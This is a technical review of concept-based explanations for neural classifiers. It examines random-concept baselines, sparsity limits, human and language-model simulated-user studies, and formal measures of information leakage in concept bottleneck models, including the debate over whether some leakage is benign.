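The position of a concept in the probe images can matter too. If all the striped probe images have their stripes on the left, the CAV represents "stripes on the left". In convolutional networks, an analyst can detect this by mapping how much of the CAV's length comes from each region of the image. Nicolson and colleagues recommend making such maps, computing CAVs at several layers, and checking that related concepts have the expected similarities.

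### Concepts that are harder to recognise than the class

Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" and "bathtub" seems to assume that the network recognises toilets and bathtubs first. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether this is realistic by training linear classifiers for the concepts on a standard network's features. They scored concepts and classes by average precision, adjusted as if all were equally rare. The median score was 7.6% for Broden's concepts against 37.5% for the Places365 scenes, and 2.3% for CUB's concepts against 65.9% for its species.

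The 2.3% is compatible with the concept accuracies above 95% reported for CBMs on CUB because the measures differ. Suppose a classifier finds 80% of the birds with an attribute and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If 100 birds in 1,000 have the attribute, it flags 80 correctly and 45 wrongly, so 64% of its flags are right. If only 5 in 1,000 have it, the rate used for CUB, it flags 4 correctly and about 50 wrongly, so only 7% are right. The adjusted scores are therefore useful for comparing concepts with classes, but not for judging how well a concept classifier works in ordinary use.

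For ten randomly chosen scenes, Ramaswamy and colleagues also looked at the five most important concepts in explanations from another post-hoc method, IBD. For every scene, at least one of these concepts was harder to learn than the scene itself. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, and all five of its concepts scored lower, from 39.9% for "toilet" to 9.6% for "screen door".

They argue that a concept must be easy to learn before it can belong in a correct explanation. That seems too strict, because a network could combine several unreliable clues into a reliable answer, much as a doctor can diagnose flu from symptoms that are each weak evidence. Some concepts also had just over ten positive examples, so the test partly measures how much data was available. Still, an explanation that relies on "screen door" needs some evidence that the network can detect screen doors.

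### Why random words can match real concepts

One control experiment for concept lists is to replace the concepts with nonsense. In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) described each CUB photo by its CLIP similarity to each phrase in a list, then trained a linear classifier on those scores. They compared a list of bird attributes from GPT-3 with a list of random combinations of one to five English words. The two lists gave about the same species accuracy with 512 phrases, and the random list was still competitive with 256. With 64 phrases, the random list's accuracy fell sharply.

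The reason is geometric. Two numbers specify a position on a map. They can be distances east and north, or distances along any two roads that aren't parallel, whatever the roads are called. CLIP describes an image with 512 numbers, and a similarity score measures how far the image lies along a phrase's direction. If 512 phrases have sufficiently different directions, their scores preserve everything in the original description, including whatever identifies the species.

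Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, turned this into a theorem. Let $z$ be the $d$ features that a frozen backbone computes for an image. A linear concept layer outputs $k$ scores, $W_c z$. Suppose that a classifier working directly on the features gives some class the score $w^\top z + b$. A label predictor that sees only the concept scores can reproduce it if there are weights $\tilde{w}$ with $W_c^\top \tilde{w} = w$. When $W_c$ is random and $k \ge d$, such weights exist with probability 1, so the bottleneck loses nothing. When $k < d$, the expected squared error $E(k)$ satisfies

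$$E(k) \le \lambda_{\max}\left(1 - \frac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w \rVert^2$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest variance of the features in any direction. The bound falls in a straight line as the list grows, and nothing in it depends on what the concepts mean. It covers real-valued scores from a linear layer, which is the usual design for CBMs on frozen backbones, but not hard 0-or-1 values.

Experiments are consistent with the theorem. In *Concept Flow Models* (2026), an ordinary CBM reached 90% accuracy with only 64 random concepts. A model that arranges its concepts in a tree reached 75% with the same number, so architecture affects how much information gets through. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that post-hoc CBMs were only slightly more accurate than random projections of the same size.

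Results also depend on which nonsense concepts are used. Yan and colleagues also tried phrases that combined random colours with the word "wings". These did worse than random words in long lists, because their directions are too similar to preserve much information, but better in short lists, where meaning begins to matter. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) used both random strings and meaningful terms that were irrelevant to the images, taken from the Wikipedia article on Roman law.

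In a concept bottleneck model (CBM), a longer concept list can raise accuracy without making the explanation better. If one CBM has 50 concepts and another has 500, their accuracies don't show which has the better concepts. Each needs to be compared with a baseline that uses a random list of the same length on the same backbone.

### Limiting the number of effective concepts

Many CBMs have long lists but use sparse label predictors, so each class depends on only part of the list. Srivastava and colleagues proposed the number of effective concepts (NEC) to measure this. It is the average number of concepts that have a non-zero weight for a class:

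$$\mathrm{NEC} = \frac{\lVert W_F \rVert_0}{C}$$

where $C$ is the number of classes and $\lVert W_F \rVert_0$ counts the non-zero weights in the label predictor. Srivastava and colleagues suggest comparing models at an NEC of 5, few enough for a user to inspect every concept behind a decision. To reach it, they start from the strongest sparsity penalty, relax it step by step until the NEC is close to 5, and then remove the smallest weights to hit the target exactly.

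The table shows accuracy at an NEC of 5. VLG-CBM, the paper's own model, uses an object detector to label the training images with concepts. LaBo takes its concepts from a language model and its scores from CLIP.

| Bottleneck | CIFAR-100, CLIP backbone | ImageNet, CLIP backbone | CUB, CLIP backbone | CUB, ResNet-18 backbone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 29.5% | 18.0% | 25.4% | 68.9% |
| Yan and colleagues | 14.6% | 3.8% | 3.6% | not applicable |
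| LaBo | 44.8% | 24.3% | 42.0% | not applicable |
| Label-free CBM | 56.5% | 52.9% | 31.4% | 53.5% |
| VLG-CBM | 65.7% | 59.7% | 60.4% | 75.8% |

With a CLIP backbone, the limit works as Srivastava and colleagues intended, and random concepts fall well behind most of the real ones. In the last column, however, a random bottleneck reaches 68.9% and beats the label-free CBM by 15 points. This is probably because the ResNet-18 used there had already learned to classify CUB's species, so its features separate them well enough that a few random combinations are sufficient.

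Methods with the same NEC can also have concept lists of different lengths. The random bottleneck for CUB has 512 units, and each of the 200 species can use a different five. The method of Yan and colleagues connects every concept to every class, so at an NEC of 5 all 200 species must share the same five concepts. This is the main reason it scored only 3.6%. In their own paper, which used a different CLIP model, the method reached 60.3% with 32 concepts in total. A fair comparison has to report both the length of the whole list and the NEC.

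A small NEC doesn't rule out leakage either. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) traces a remaining leak in VLG-CBM to how it labels training images. For a photo of a crow, the detector checks only for the concepts on the crow list. If a concept is on no other class's list, the training labels can mark it as present only in photos of crows, and the unit trained on it may learn to detect crows instead of the concept. One such unit per class would be enough to leak the class label.

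Some newer comparisons handle list size better. *AnyBottle* (2026) plots each model's accuracy gap to the original network against its number of concepts, so readers can compare models at any list size. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) gives every model the same list and leaves out a method that couldn't accept a given list.

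Showing users only the largest contributions is not a substitute for limiting how many concepts the model uses. Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the five largest weights per class on CUB. This changed 49% of the label-free CBM's predictions and 81% of LaBo's, compared with 0.12% for the VLG-CBM already trained to an NEC of 5. For the two unrestricted models, a top-five display would often have left out concepts that decided the prediction.

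### How many concepts people can use

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the limits of human readers with 125 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who on average had little knowledge of machine learning. Each worker saw a photo with a list of concepts and ticked the ones that were present. The page used the ticks to calculate a score for each of four scene types, and the worker then guessed which type the network had predicted. A control group saw ten example images for each scene type instead of concepts.

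| Explanation | Participants | Median time per photo | Concepts present that people recognised | Accuracy in predicting the network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 25 | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 25 | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 50 | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 25 | 11.6 s | not applicable | 60.0% |

The study's design favoured concept explanations because it used only photos for which the correct ticks gave the network's prediction the highest score. Anyone who recognised every concept would therefore have scored 100%. For the concept groups, the last column is based on the scores that the ticks produced, not on the workers' own guesses.

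The 4.8-point advantage over examples is too small to mean much. The standard deviations were 23.9 and 30.2 points, and if they describe variation between participants, the difference has a standard error of nearly 8 points. The drop in recognition from 8 to 32 concepts is better supported, at 14.9 points with a standard error of about 6.6.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend explanations with at most 32 concepts, but their experiment doesn't show a threshold at 32. Recognition was already falling at 16 concepts, and no participant did the task with 64. The limit is based mainly on a separate question about preferences, in which 82% of participants chose explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% chose 64. They acknowledge that developers debugging a model might accept longer explanations.

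### Simulated users

Human studies are expensive, so some researchers replace the participants with language models. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a description of a text classification task, examples of a classifier's predictions and, in some conditions, a concept-based explanation of the classifier. The language model then predicted the classifier's output on new texts, without explanations for them. This let them run 24,560 experimental settings with GPT-4o-mini for about $7.

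When the classes had their real names, explanations made no detectable difference. GPT-4o-mini seemed to classify the texts itself and ignore the concepts. When the names were replaced with neutral labels, such as "Class_0" for "surgeon", explanations clearly helped. The ranking of explanation methods was similar when two Gemini models replaced GPT-4o-mini, but Poché and colleagues say there is no proof that human users would produce the same one.

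The follow-up *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) broadly reproduced the ranking with other language models but found serious problems with the test. The classifier got half of the new texts wrong, so a simulated user that always gave the correct label would score 50%. On several datasets, simulated users given the class names but no examples or explanations scored over 70%, because they made many of the same mistakes as the classifier. With real class names, explanations added only small gains for three of the four language models, and the fourth showed the reverse pattern. For texts about dentists, physicians and surgeons, two methods both scored 71.2%, although one described "dentist" with words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth" and the other gave "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against the class.

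Hiding the class names creates a different loophole. The 2026 paper added a baseline that uses the class names as concepts, so its explanation for Class_0 is "surgeon". This baseline gives no information about how the classifier works, but it beat every real method because it reveals which class each code stands for. Simulated-user tests need this baseline for the same reason that CBM evaluations need random concepts.

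These results are consistent with the small benefit in the human study, but they don't test the limit of 32. The 2025 experiments tried between 3 and 500 concepts, and the best number was often very high, but the prompts showed only the most important concepts. The 2026 experiments used language models with at most 15 billion parameters and no reasoning, so stronger models might make better use of explanations. *Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) used human evaluators to support the interpretability of its own post-hoc CBM, not to test how many concepts a person can follow.

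## Concept accuracy and information leakage: formal measures and how they were tested

Besides images, labels and a concept list, a benchmark needs a way to score the concept predictions. Four measures are common, and they can give conflicting results for the same detector. A detector can also score perfectly on all four while its output contains much more information than the concept it is named after.

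### Accuracy, F1, AUC and average precision

Accuracy is the share of present-or-absent answers that are correct, and it overstates how well detectors recognize rare concepts. If 10 of every 100 birds have a hooked bill, a detector that always answers "absent" is 90% accurate without using the photos.

The F1 score exposes this detector. It combines precision (the share of "present" answers that are right) with recall (the share of hooked bills that the detector finds):

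$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ counts correct "present" answers, $FP$ wrong "present" answers and $FN$ missed hooked bills. The always-absent detector finds no hooked bills, so its F1 is 0. But F1 depends on which value counts as "present". If the researchers had named the concept "bill not hooked", the same constant answer would count as "present" and give an F1 of 0.95.

ROC AUC (AUC for short) avoids both problems. It is the probability that a random photo with the concept gets a higher score than a random photo without it, with ties counting as half. The always-absent detector gives every photo the same score, so its AUC is 0.5, the same as guessing. AUC also needs no threshold, which matters when comparing the two families. A CBM's unit outputs a probability, so 0.5 is the obvious threshold. A CAV's classifier also has a decision boundary, but the analyst fits it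 on a probe dataset in which the concept may be far more common than in the test photos.

Average precision sorts the photos by score and averages the precision at each rank where a photo with the concept appears. A random detector scores roughly the concept's frequency, 0.10 for the hooked bill, so common concepts look easier than rare ones. Normalised average precision corrects for this by computing precision as if every concept had the same frequency $\pi$:

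$$P = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi) F}$$

where $R$ is recall and $F$ is the share of photos without the concept that the detector wrongly flags. Ramaswamy and colleagues made this kind of adjustment when they compared concepts with classes. The scores mean little unless the paper states $\pi$.

The choice of measure can reverse a ranking of models. Saralajew and colleagues trained three models on CUB's image-level labels. The joint CBM had 80.2% concept accuracy and an AUC of 64.0%, the concept embedding model had 79.8% and 66.6%, and the CBM that scores each concept from one small patch had 74.8% and 70.2%. The patch model ranks last on accuracy but first on AUC. One possible reason is that its scores span a narrow range, so a threshold of 0.5 may separate them poorly even though the model orders the photos best.

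### A perfect detector that leaks

Leakage is information in a learned concept's value beyond what the true concept carries. The measures above can miss it, as a small example shows. Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be two fair coin flips, and let the label $y$ be 1 if either flip is 1. Suppose a network has learned the following values for $c_1$.

| True $c_1$ | True $c_2$ | Label $y$ | Learned value of $c_1$ |
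|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

Rounding the learned value at 0.5 gives the correct $c_1$ in every row, so accuracy and F1 are perfect. Every row with $c_1 = 1$ also has a higher learned value than every row with $c_1 = 0$, so AUC and average precision are perfect too. Yet the learned value also determines the label, since 0.1 means $y = 0$ and anything higher means $y = 1$. The true $c_1$ does not determine the label, because $y$ can be either 0 or 1 when $c_1 = 0$.

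This matters when someone intervenes. The label predictor could ignore $c_2$ and predict 1 whenever the learned value exceeds 0.25. In the second row, an expert who confirms that $c_1$ is absent replaces 0.4 with 0, which changes the predicted label from right to wrong even though neither the expert nor the concept detector made a mistake.

Information theory offers a way to measure the leak. The entropy $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and the mutual information $I(c_1; y)$ is how much knowing $c_1$ reduces it. The label is 1 in three cases out of four, so $H(y) = 0.811$ bits. Once the true $c_1$ is known, the remaining uncertainty is 0 bits if $c_1 = 1$ and 1 bit if $c_1 = 0$, which averages 0.5 bits. So $I(c_1; y) = 0.811 - 0.5 = 0.311$ bits, or 38% of the label's entropy. Knowing the learned value removes all the uncertainty, so the excess is 62% of the entropy.

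### Impurity scores

Mutual information is hard to estimate from data, so Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023) used small neural networks instead in *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation*. Their oracle impurity score (OIS) tests whether the learned value of one concept predicts other concepts better or worse than it should.

1. For each pair of concepts $i$ and $j$, train a small network to predict the true $c_j$ from the learned $\hat{c}_i$, and record its AUC on test data. With $k$ concepts this gives a $k \times k$ matrix, $\pi(\hat{c}, c)$.
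2. Do the same with the true $c_i$ as the input. The resulting matrix, $\pi(c, c)$, shows how well the concepts predict one another in reality.
3. Subtract, square the entries, add them up, take the square root and rescale:

$$\mathrm{OIS} = \frac{2}{k} \left\lVert \pi(\hat{c}, c) - \pi(c, c) \right\rVert_F$$

The OIS runs from 0 to 1. In the coin example, the learned $c_1$ predicts $c_2$ with an AUC of 0.875 when it should be 0.5. If the learned $c_2$ carries no extra information about $c_1$, the OIS is 0.375.

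Because step 3 squares the differences, a shortfall counts as much as an excess. A model that predicts its concepts badly therefore gets a positive OIS even if nothing leaks. The calculation doesn't use the task label, so information about the label affects the score only if it also predicts other concepts.

The niche impurity score (NIS) looks for information spread across several learned concepts. For each true concept, the niche is the set of learned concepts whose correlation with it is above a threshold $\beta$. The procedure hides the niche and measures, again by AUC, how well a classifier predicts the true concept from what remains. It then averages over concepts and thresholds:

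$$\mathrm{NIS} = \int_0^1 \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{NI}_i(\beta)\, d\beta$$

where $\mathrm{NI}_i(\beta)$ is the AUC for concept $i$. In practice $\beta$ goes from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. A score of 0.5 means that the remaining concepts reveal nothing.

Real models won't reach 0.5, for two reasons unrelated to leakage. First, the NIS doesn't subtract a baseline for concepts that are truly correlated. Second, once $\beta$ passes the correlation between a concept and its own unit, that unit drops out of the niche and helps to predict the concept. For a unit with a correlation of 0.8, this happens over a fifth of the range of $\beta$.

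To test the scores, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues built two artificial representations of five correlated concepts. In the pure one, a present concept gets a random value between 0.95 and 1, and an absent one a random value between 0 and 0.05. The impure one uses the same two ranges but divides each into 16 slots, and the choice of slot encodes the other four concepts. Both allow perfect concept accuracy. The OIS was 4.7% for the pure version and 22.6% for the impure one, and the NIS was 66.3% and 72.4%. Four metrics from research on disentangled representations differed by half a percentage point or less between the two versions.

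The OIS detected the leak but understated its size. Each impure value contains every other concept in full, so a network that decoded the slots perfectly would have raised the OIS to about 75%. The slots are only 0.003 wide, and the small networks evidently recovered less than half of this information.

The same paper links impurity to interventions. On dSprites, a set of generated images of simple shapes, a CBM using concept probabilities and one using concept logits had similar concept and task accuracy. Correcting randomly chosen concepts helped the CBM using probabilities but hurt the one using logits, which had higher OIS and NIS.

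### Concepts-task and interconcept leakage

In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues return to mutual information and separate two kinds of leak. Write $u(a) = I(a; y)/H(y)$ for the share of the label's entropy that goes away once $a$ is known. The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) of concept $i$ is the learned concept's excess over the true one:

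$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\big(0,\ u(\hat{c}_i) - u(c_i)\big)$$

For the learned $c_1$ in the coin example this is $1 - 0.38 = 0.62$. The interconcept leakage score (ICL) of a pair is the excess information that two learned concepts carry about each other. With $r(a, b) = I(a; b)/\sqrt{H(a)\,H(b)}$ as the scaled information between two variables, it is

$$\mathrm{ICL}_{ij} = \max\big(0,\ r(\hat{c}_i, \hat{c}_j) - r(c_i, c_j)\big)$$

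The true term is zero because the two coins are independent. The learned $c_1$ reveals $c_2$ half the time, and the score is 0.41 when $c_2$ is clean. A model's overall CTL is the average over its concepts, and its overall ICL is the average over pairs of concepts. Unlike the OIS, both scores ignore cases where a learned concept carries too little information, because such a concept is badly learned, not leaky.

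Parisini and colleagues say that model A leaks more than model B if both scores are clearly higher for A, or if one is and the other is statistically equal. If one score is clearly higher for A and the other for B, the rule does not rank the models.

To validate the scores they needed an outside measure of harm, and they used the loss of accuracy under full intervention:

$$S_{int} = A_{ref} - A_{true}$$

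$A_{true}$ is the accuracy of the model's label predictor when it receives the true value of every concept. $A_{ref}$ is the accuracy of a label predictor of the same form trained on true concepts from the start. Subtracting from $A_{ref}$ avoids penalising a model for a label that its type of predictor couldn't have learned. The order of corrections doesn't affect the score, which is calculated only at the end point, where every concept is correct.

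### How well the leakage scores predict failed interventions

The first test used pairs of CBMs with nearly identical accuracy.

| Dataset | Model | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy | Intervention score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy (numerical data) | Probabilities, $\lambda = 5$ | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0.000 |
| TabularToy | Logits, $\lambda = 5$ | 99.5% | 99.1% | 0.301 |
| dSprites | Logits, $\lambda = 5$ | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0.000 |
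| dSprites | Logits, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 99.2% | 96.5% | 0.139 |
| 3dshapes (generated scenes) | Probabilities, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 100% | 100% | 0.000 |
| 3dshapes | Probabilities, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 100% | 100% | 0.674 |

The model in the last row gets every concept and every label right. Replacing its concept values with the true ones moves each value to exactly 0 or 1 without changing whether any concept counts as present, but label accuracy drops to about 33%. The label predictor had been relying on small differences between values, as in the coin example. CTL and ICL identified the leakier model in all three pairs, while the OIS varied too much between repeated evaluations to distinguish them.

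The second test used hard CBMs, which the paper treats as leakage-free by definition. CTL and ICL were close to zero on every dataset, but the OIS was not, and its values were similar to those for the leaky models in the table. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, also found non-zero impurity in hard CBMs. On CUB, independently trained hard CBMs had an OIS of 3.8% with all concepts and 12.3% with a random half removed. In their row for the soft joint CBM, the OIS and NIS, including the error ranges, match digit for digit the 2023 impurity paper's figures for the artificial pure representation. This suggests a transcription error, so the row needs checking before anyone cites it.

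The near-zero CTL of hard models on CUB is weak evidence, because the score could hardly be anything else. With voted labels, the species determines every concept, so each true concept already carries as much information about the species as a binary value with that frequency can. A hard prediction can carry more only if it marks the concept as present at a rate closer to one half than the true concept does.

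Combinations of hard concept values can also identify the species. Saralajew and colleagues rounded the concept predictions of a joint CBM trained on image-level labels and fitted a linear classifier to them. Its species accuracy was 52.1%, compared with 37.5% for the best classifier on the true image-level labels. They also trained concept predictors on voted labels without a species loss. Rounded scores from a standard backbone still gave 72.6% species accuracy, and restricting each score to a 33-pixel patch reduced this to 46.0%. Adding a species loss to the patch model raised species accuracy to 55.3% but lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%.

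In the third test, Parisini and colleagues trained many CBMs, with probabilities and with logits, at a range of $\lambda$ values. They then correlated each score with the intervention score. HAM10K, one of the datasets below, contains photos of skin lesions with 18 labelled attributes.

| Dataset | CTL | ICL | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy, weakly correlated concepts | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
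| TabularToy, strongly correlated concepts | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| dSprites, uncorrelated concepts | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| dSprites, correlated concepts | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 3dshapes, uncorrelated concepts | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 3dshapes, correlated concepts | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| CUB | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| HAM10K | 0.49 | 0.41 | -0.06 |

CTL outperforms the OIS on all eight datasets, but ICL does so on only five, so the paper's claim that both systematically outperform it is too strong. On the real photos the advantage is large, but CTL still accounts for only about half of the variation in intervention loss on CUB (correlation 0.72) and about a quarter on HAM10K (0.49).

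Even that may be partly due to $\lambda$. Weak concept supervision increases leakage and also makes interventions less effective, so any quantity that tracks $\lambda$ would correlate with the intervention score. The two TabularToy models have the same $\lambda$, so they are better evidence that CTL and ICL measure something beyond it, but they are only one pair.

The scores did change as expected when the researchers varied other suspected causes of leakage. Removing concepts from the training set increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Using a linear label predictor when the label wasn't a linear function of the concepts increased it in 7 of 9. Raising $\lambda$ reduced leakage but never to zero, and the minimum was higher for logits than for probabilities.

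### What the estimates leave uncertain

The coin example has four equally likely cases, so its mutual information can be calculated exactly. Real concept values are continuous, so Parisini and colleagues estimate the information from the distances between each data point and its three nearest neighbours. The bias of such estimators depends on the number of dimensions, so CTL can't be used for the vectors of a concept embedding model, because the formula would subtract an estimate for a single number from an estimate for, say, 16 numbers. For those models, the paper reports the vectors' information about the label without subtracting anything. The results can be compared among concept embedding models but not with CBMs.

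CTL can be computed on a concept embedding model's probabilities instead, but the result is misleading because the label predictor takes the vectors as input. As concept supervision increased, leakage in the probabilities fell while the vectors held more and more information about other concepts. The intervention score doesn't reliably reveal leakage either, because concept embedding models are trained with interventions, and some with severe leakage lose no accuracy when every concept is corrected.

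ICL is also difficult to apply to continuous values, because its range of 0 to 1 relies on the entropies of discrete variables. The usual entropy formula for continuous variables depends on the units, so multiplying every logit by ten changes the entropy even though the information stays the same. For values between 0 and 1, that entropy can't be positive. The score therefore depends on how the software handles entropy, and two implementations may give different scores.

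ICL scores from different papers may not use the same formula. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) adopts both scores, but its ICL scales the true concepts' shared information by the entropies of the learned concepts instead of the true ones. Suppose two true concepts always agree, and their learned values also share one hidden bit that is independent of both. The original formula gives 0, while this one gives 0.5.

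Averaging over single concepts and pairs also misses information that is only present in a combination of concepts. For example, one learned concept could contain a random bit and another the same bit, flipped whenever $y = 1$. Neither concept alone gives any information about the label, so CTL is zero, even though the two together determine the label.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, avoid this problem by treating all concepts at once. They measure how much the learned concepts add to the true ones:

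$$I(y; \hat{c} \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c)$$

Information leakage can be estimated by training one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true and learned concepts together, then comparing their losses. On synthetic data with a controlled amount of leakage, the estimate generally fell as the leakage did. But it depended on the type of classifier, and gradient-boosted trees (XGBoost) were the most reliable. The estimate was also sometimes below zero, although the true amount of leakage cannot be negative.

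In the coin example, this measure is 0 because the two true coins already determine $y$, while the CTL of $c_1$ is 0.62. Both values are correct because the bottleneck contains no information that the full set of true concepts lacks, but encodes some of it under the wrong concept. This is a problem for a user who reads or corrects one concept at a time, and only CTL reveals it.

### The case for leakage

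All of these papers treat leakage as a defect. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), who led the earlier work on the impurity scores, argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that some of the leakage those scores penalise is necessary.

The argument starts from incomplete concept sets. If the label depends on something the concepts leave out, as "reptile" depends on scales, a model restricted to the concepts can't be accurate. Concept sets are usually incomplete, because concept labels are expensive and nobody can list in advance every concept a task will need. To be accurate anyway, a model must get the missing information from the input, and any way of doing so counts as leakage.

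Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. $R$ denotes the part of the representation that stays in place during an intervention.

- Sufficiency: $I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C)$. The part left in place holds all the information about the label that the input has and the concepts lack.
- Localisation: what a concept contributes to predicting the label sits in the component that an intervention overwrites, and not somewhere else as well.

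The first condition uses nearly the same quantity that Makonnen and colleagues propose as a measure of leakage. They want it to be zero, whereas Espinosa Zarlenga wants it to be as large as the input allows.

To encourage sufficiency, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term $L_{int}$ to the training loss, which is the task loss after replacing every concept with its true value. The reasoning takes two steps. With a flexible enough label predictor, the lowest cross-entropy loss it can reach is the uncertainty that remains once $C$ and $R$ are known:

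$$\min L_{int} = H(Y \mid C, R) = H(Y \mid C) - I(Y; R \mid C)$$

$H(Y \mid C)$ depends only on the data, so lowering the loss means raising $I(Y; R \mid C)$. The derivation assumes that interventions are localised. The only support for this assumption is a hypothesis that networks tend to learn simple solutions, and that reading a concept from the place where interventions put it is simpler than storing it twice.

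The main experiment uses 7 of CUB's 28 attribute groups, which leaves 22 concepts. It compares a leaky model, a hybrid CBM with 500 extra units that have no concept labels, with an independently trained CBM.

| | Hybrid CBM with $L_{int}$ | Independent CBM |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Concept AUC | 93.7% | 93.9% |

The hybrid model's accuracy also rose as concepts were corrected, but only when it was trained with $L_{int}$. To check whether the hybrid used the concepts sensibly, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights for each species in its label predictor with those in the independent CBM's. The two models shared 4.31 of the five on average. Two independent CBMs that differed only in their random seed shared 4.45, and a hybrid trained without $L_{int}$ shared 2.01 with the independent CBM.

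The pattern held on four more tasks, including AwA2 with only 9 of its 85 attributes, but only for models whose leaked information remains after an intervention. A joint CBM encodes a concept and the leaked information in the same number, so correcting the concept erases the leak. On AwA2, joint CBMs trained with $L_{int}$ were more accurate than the independent CBM at first, but lost accuracy as concepts were corrected.

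### Objections and the best reply

The 26-point gap in accuracy doesn't isolate missing concepts as the reason leakage helps. Parisini and colleagues trained a small neural network on the true values of 22 CUB concepts, apparently the same subset, and it identified the species 83.6% of the time. If the subsets match, a model that predicted those concepts perfectly could beat the leaky hybrid without any leakage, although perfect predictions of CUB's voted labels may be impossible for photos that hide the relevant parts. On the same assumption, missing concepts would explain about 16 of the 52 points that the independent CBM loses, and the rest would come from wrong concept predictions and its linear label predictor.

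The comparison of weights is also incomplete, because it shows only that the largest weights fall on the same concepts. Together, 500 smaller weights can outweigh five large ones, and the extra units can take values outside the range 0 to 1. The combined effect of these units must be considerable, because information from outside the 22 concept scores can reach the label predictor only through them.

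Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that with an incomplete concept set, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. This seems to confuse the prediction with the true label. A hard CBM's prediction follows entirely from its listed concepts, even when they are too few to identify the species correctly. The choice is between a prediction that is right 47.6% of the time with a full account of its inputs, and one that is right 73.3% of the time with a partial account. Parisini and colleagues give an example where a partial account would be dangerous. A model recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a local biopsy, but the concept values also encode whether metastases are present. A clinician who corrects the tumour grade would then change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to grade.

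The most direct reply is Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, with Espinosa Zarlenga as a co-author. It defines the harm of correcting a set of concepts $S$ as the change in expected loss:

$$\eta(S) = \mathcal{R}_S - \mathcal{R}_\varnothing$$

Here $\mathcal{R}_S$ is the expected loss after the corrections and $\mathcal{R}_\varnothing$ is the expected loss before them. The paper proves that $\eta$ can be arbitrarily large even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as you like. For example, a model may often miss hooked bills, and its extra units may have learned to compensate. When an expert corrects the bill, the compensation remains and pushes the prediction the wrong way.

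The theorem overturns less than it may seem to. Espinosa Zarlenga had already written that the two conditions can't guarantee useful interventions, because their usefulness also depends on the label predictor. The theorem adds that this problem remains even when the label predictor is optimal for uncorrected inputs. The "arbitrarily large" claim relies on squared error, which has no upper limit, whereas an error rate can't exceed 100%.

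$L_{int}$ trains the model for the case where an expert corrects every concept, but real users will correct a few and stop. Verghese and colleagues drew 80 sets of 50 concepts from CUB, trained hybrid CBMs on each set and followed 512 random orders of correction. They count an order as harmful if the loss at some intermediate point is higher than with no corrections.

| Training | Mean harm after all corrections | Mean worst harm along the way | Harmful paths | Species accuracy |
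|---|---|---|---|---|
| With $L_{int}$ | -0.0019 | 0.0054 | 91.2% | 78.2% |
| With $L_{int}$ and $L_{mono}$ | not given | 0.0004 | 51.4% | 78.1% |

Without either extra loss, the mean harm after all corrections was 0.0198. So $L_{int}$ fixed the end point and left most of the paths harmful. The added term $L_{mono}$ penalises any single correction that raises the loss:

$$L_{mono} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0,\ \ell_{S \cup \{i\}} - \ell_S\right)\right]$$

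where $\ell_S$ is the loss on one example after correcting the concepts in $S$, and $i$ is the next concept to correct.

The 91.2% sounds worse than it is, because a path counts as harmful if the loss increases at all. If the loss is cross-entropy, as is usual for classification, an increase of 0.0054 means the probability of the correct species fell by about half a percent of its value. But harm grew as the concept sets became less complete, where benign leakage was supposed to help. The evidence supports Espinosa Zarlenga's claim that a leaky model can respond well to interventions, but tests at the end point can't establish it.

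### Ranking by leakage or reporting it

A benchmark shouldn't rank models by leakage, because the top-ranked model might not use its concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues computed both scores for four architectures, using one random seed for each.

| Model | CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|
| Energy-based CBM | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |
| CBM | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic CBM | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |

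The energy-based CBM easily gets the best leakage score because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. It can therefore predict the label without extra information leaking into the concepts.

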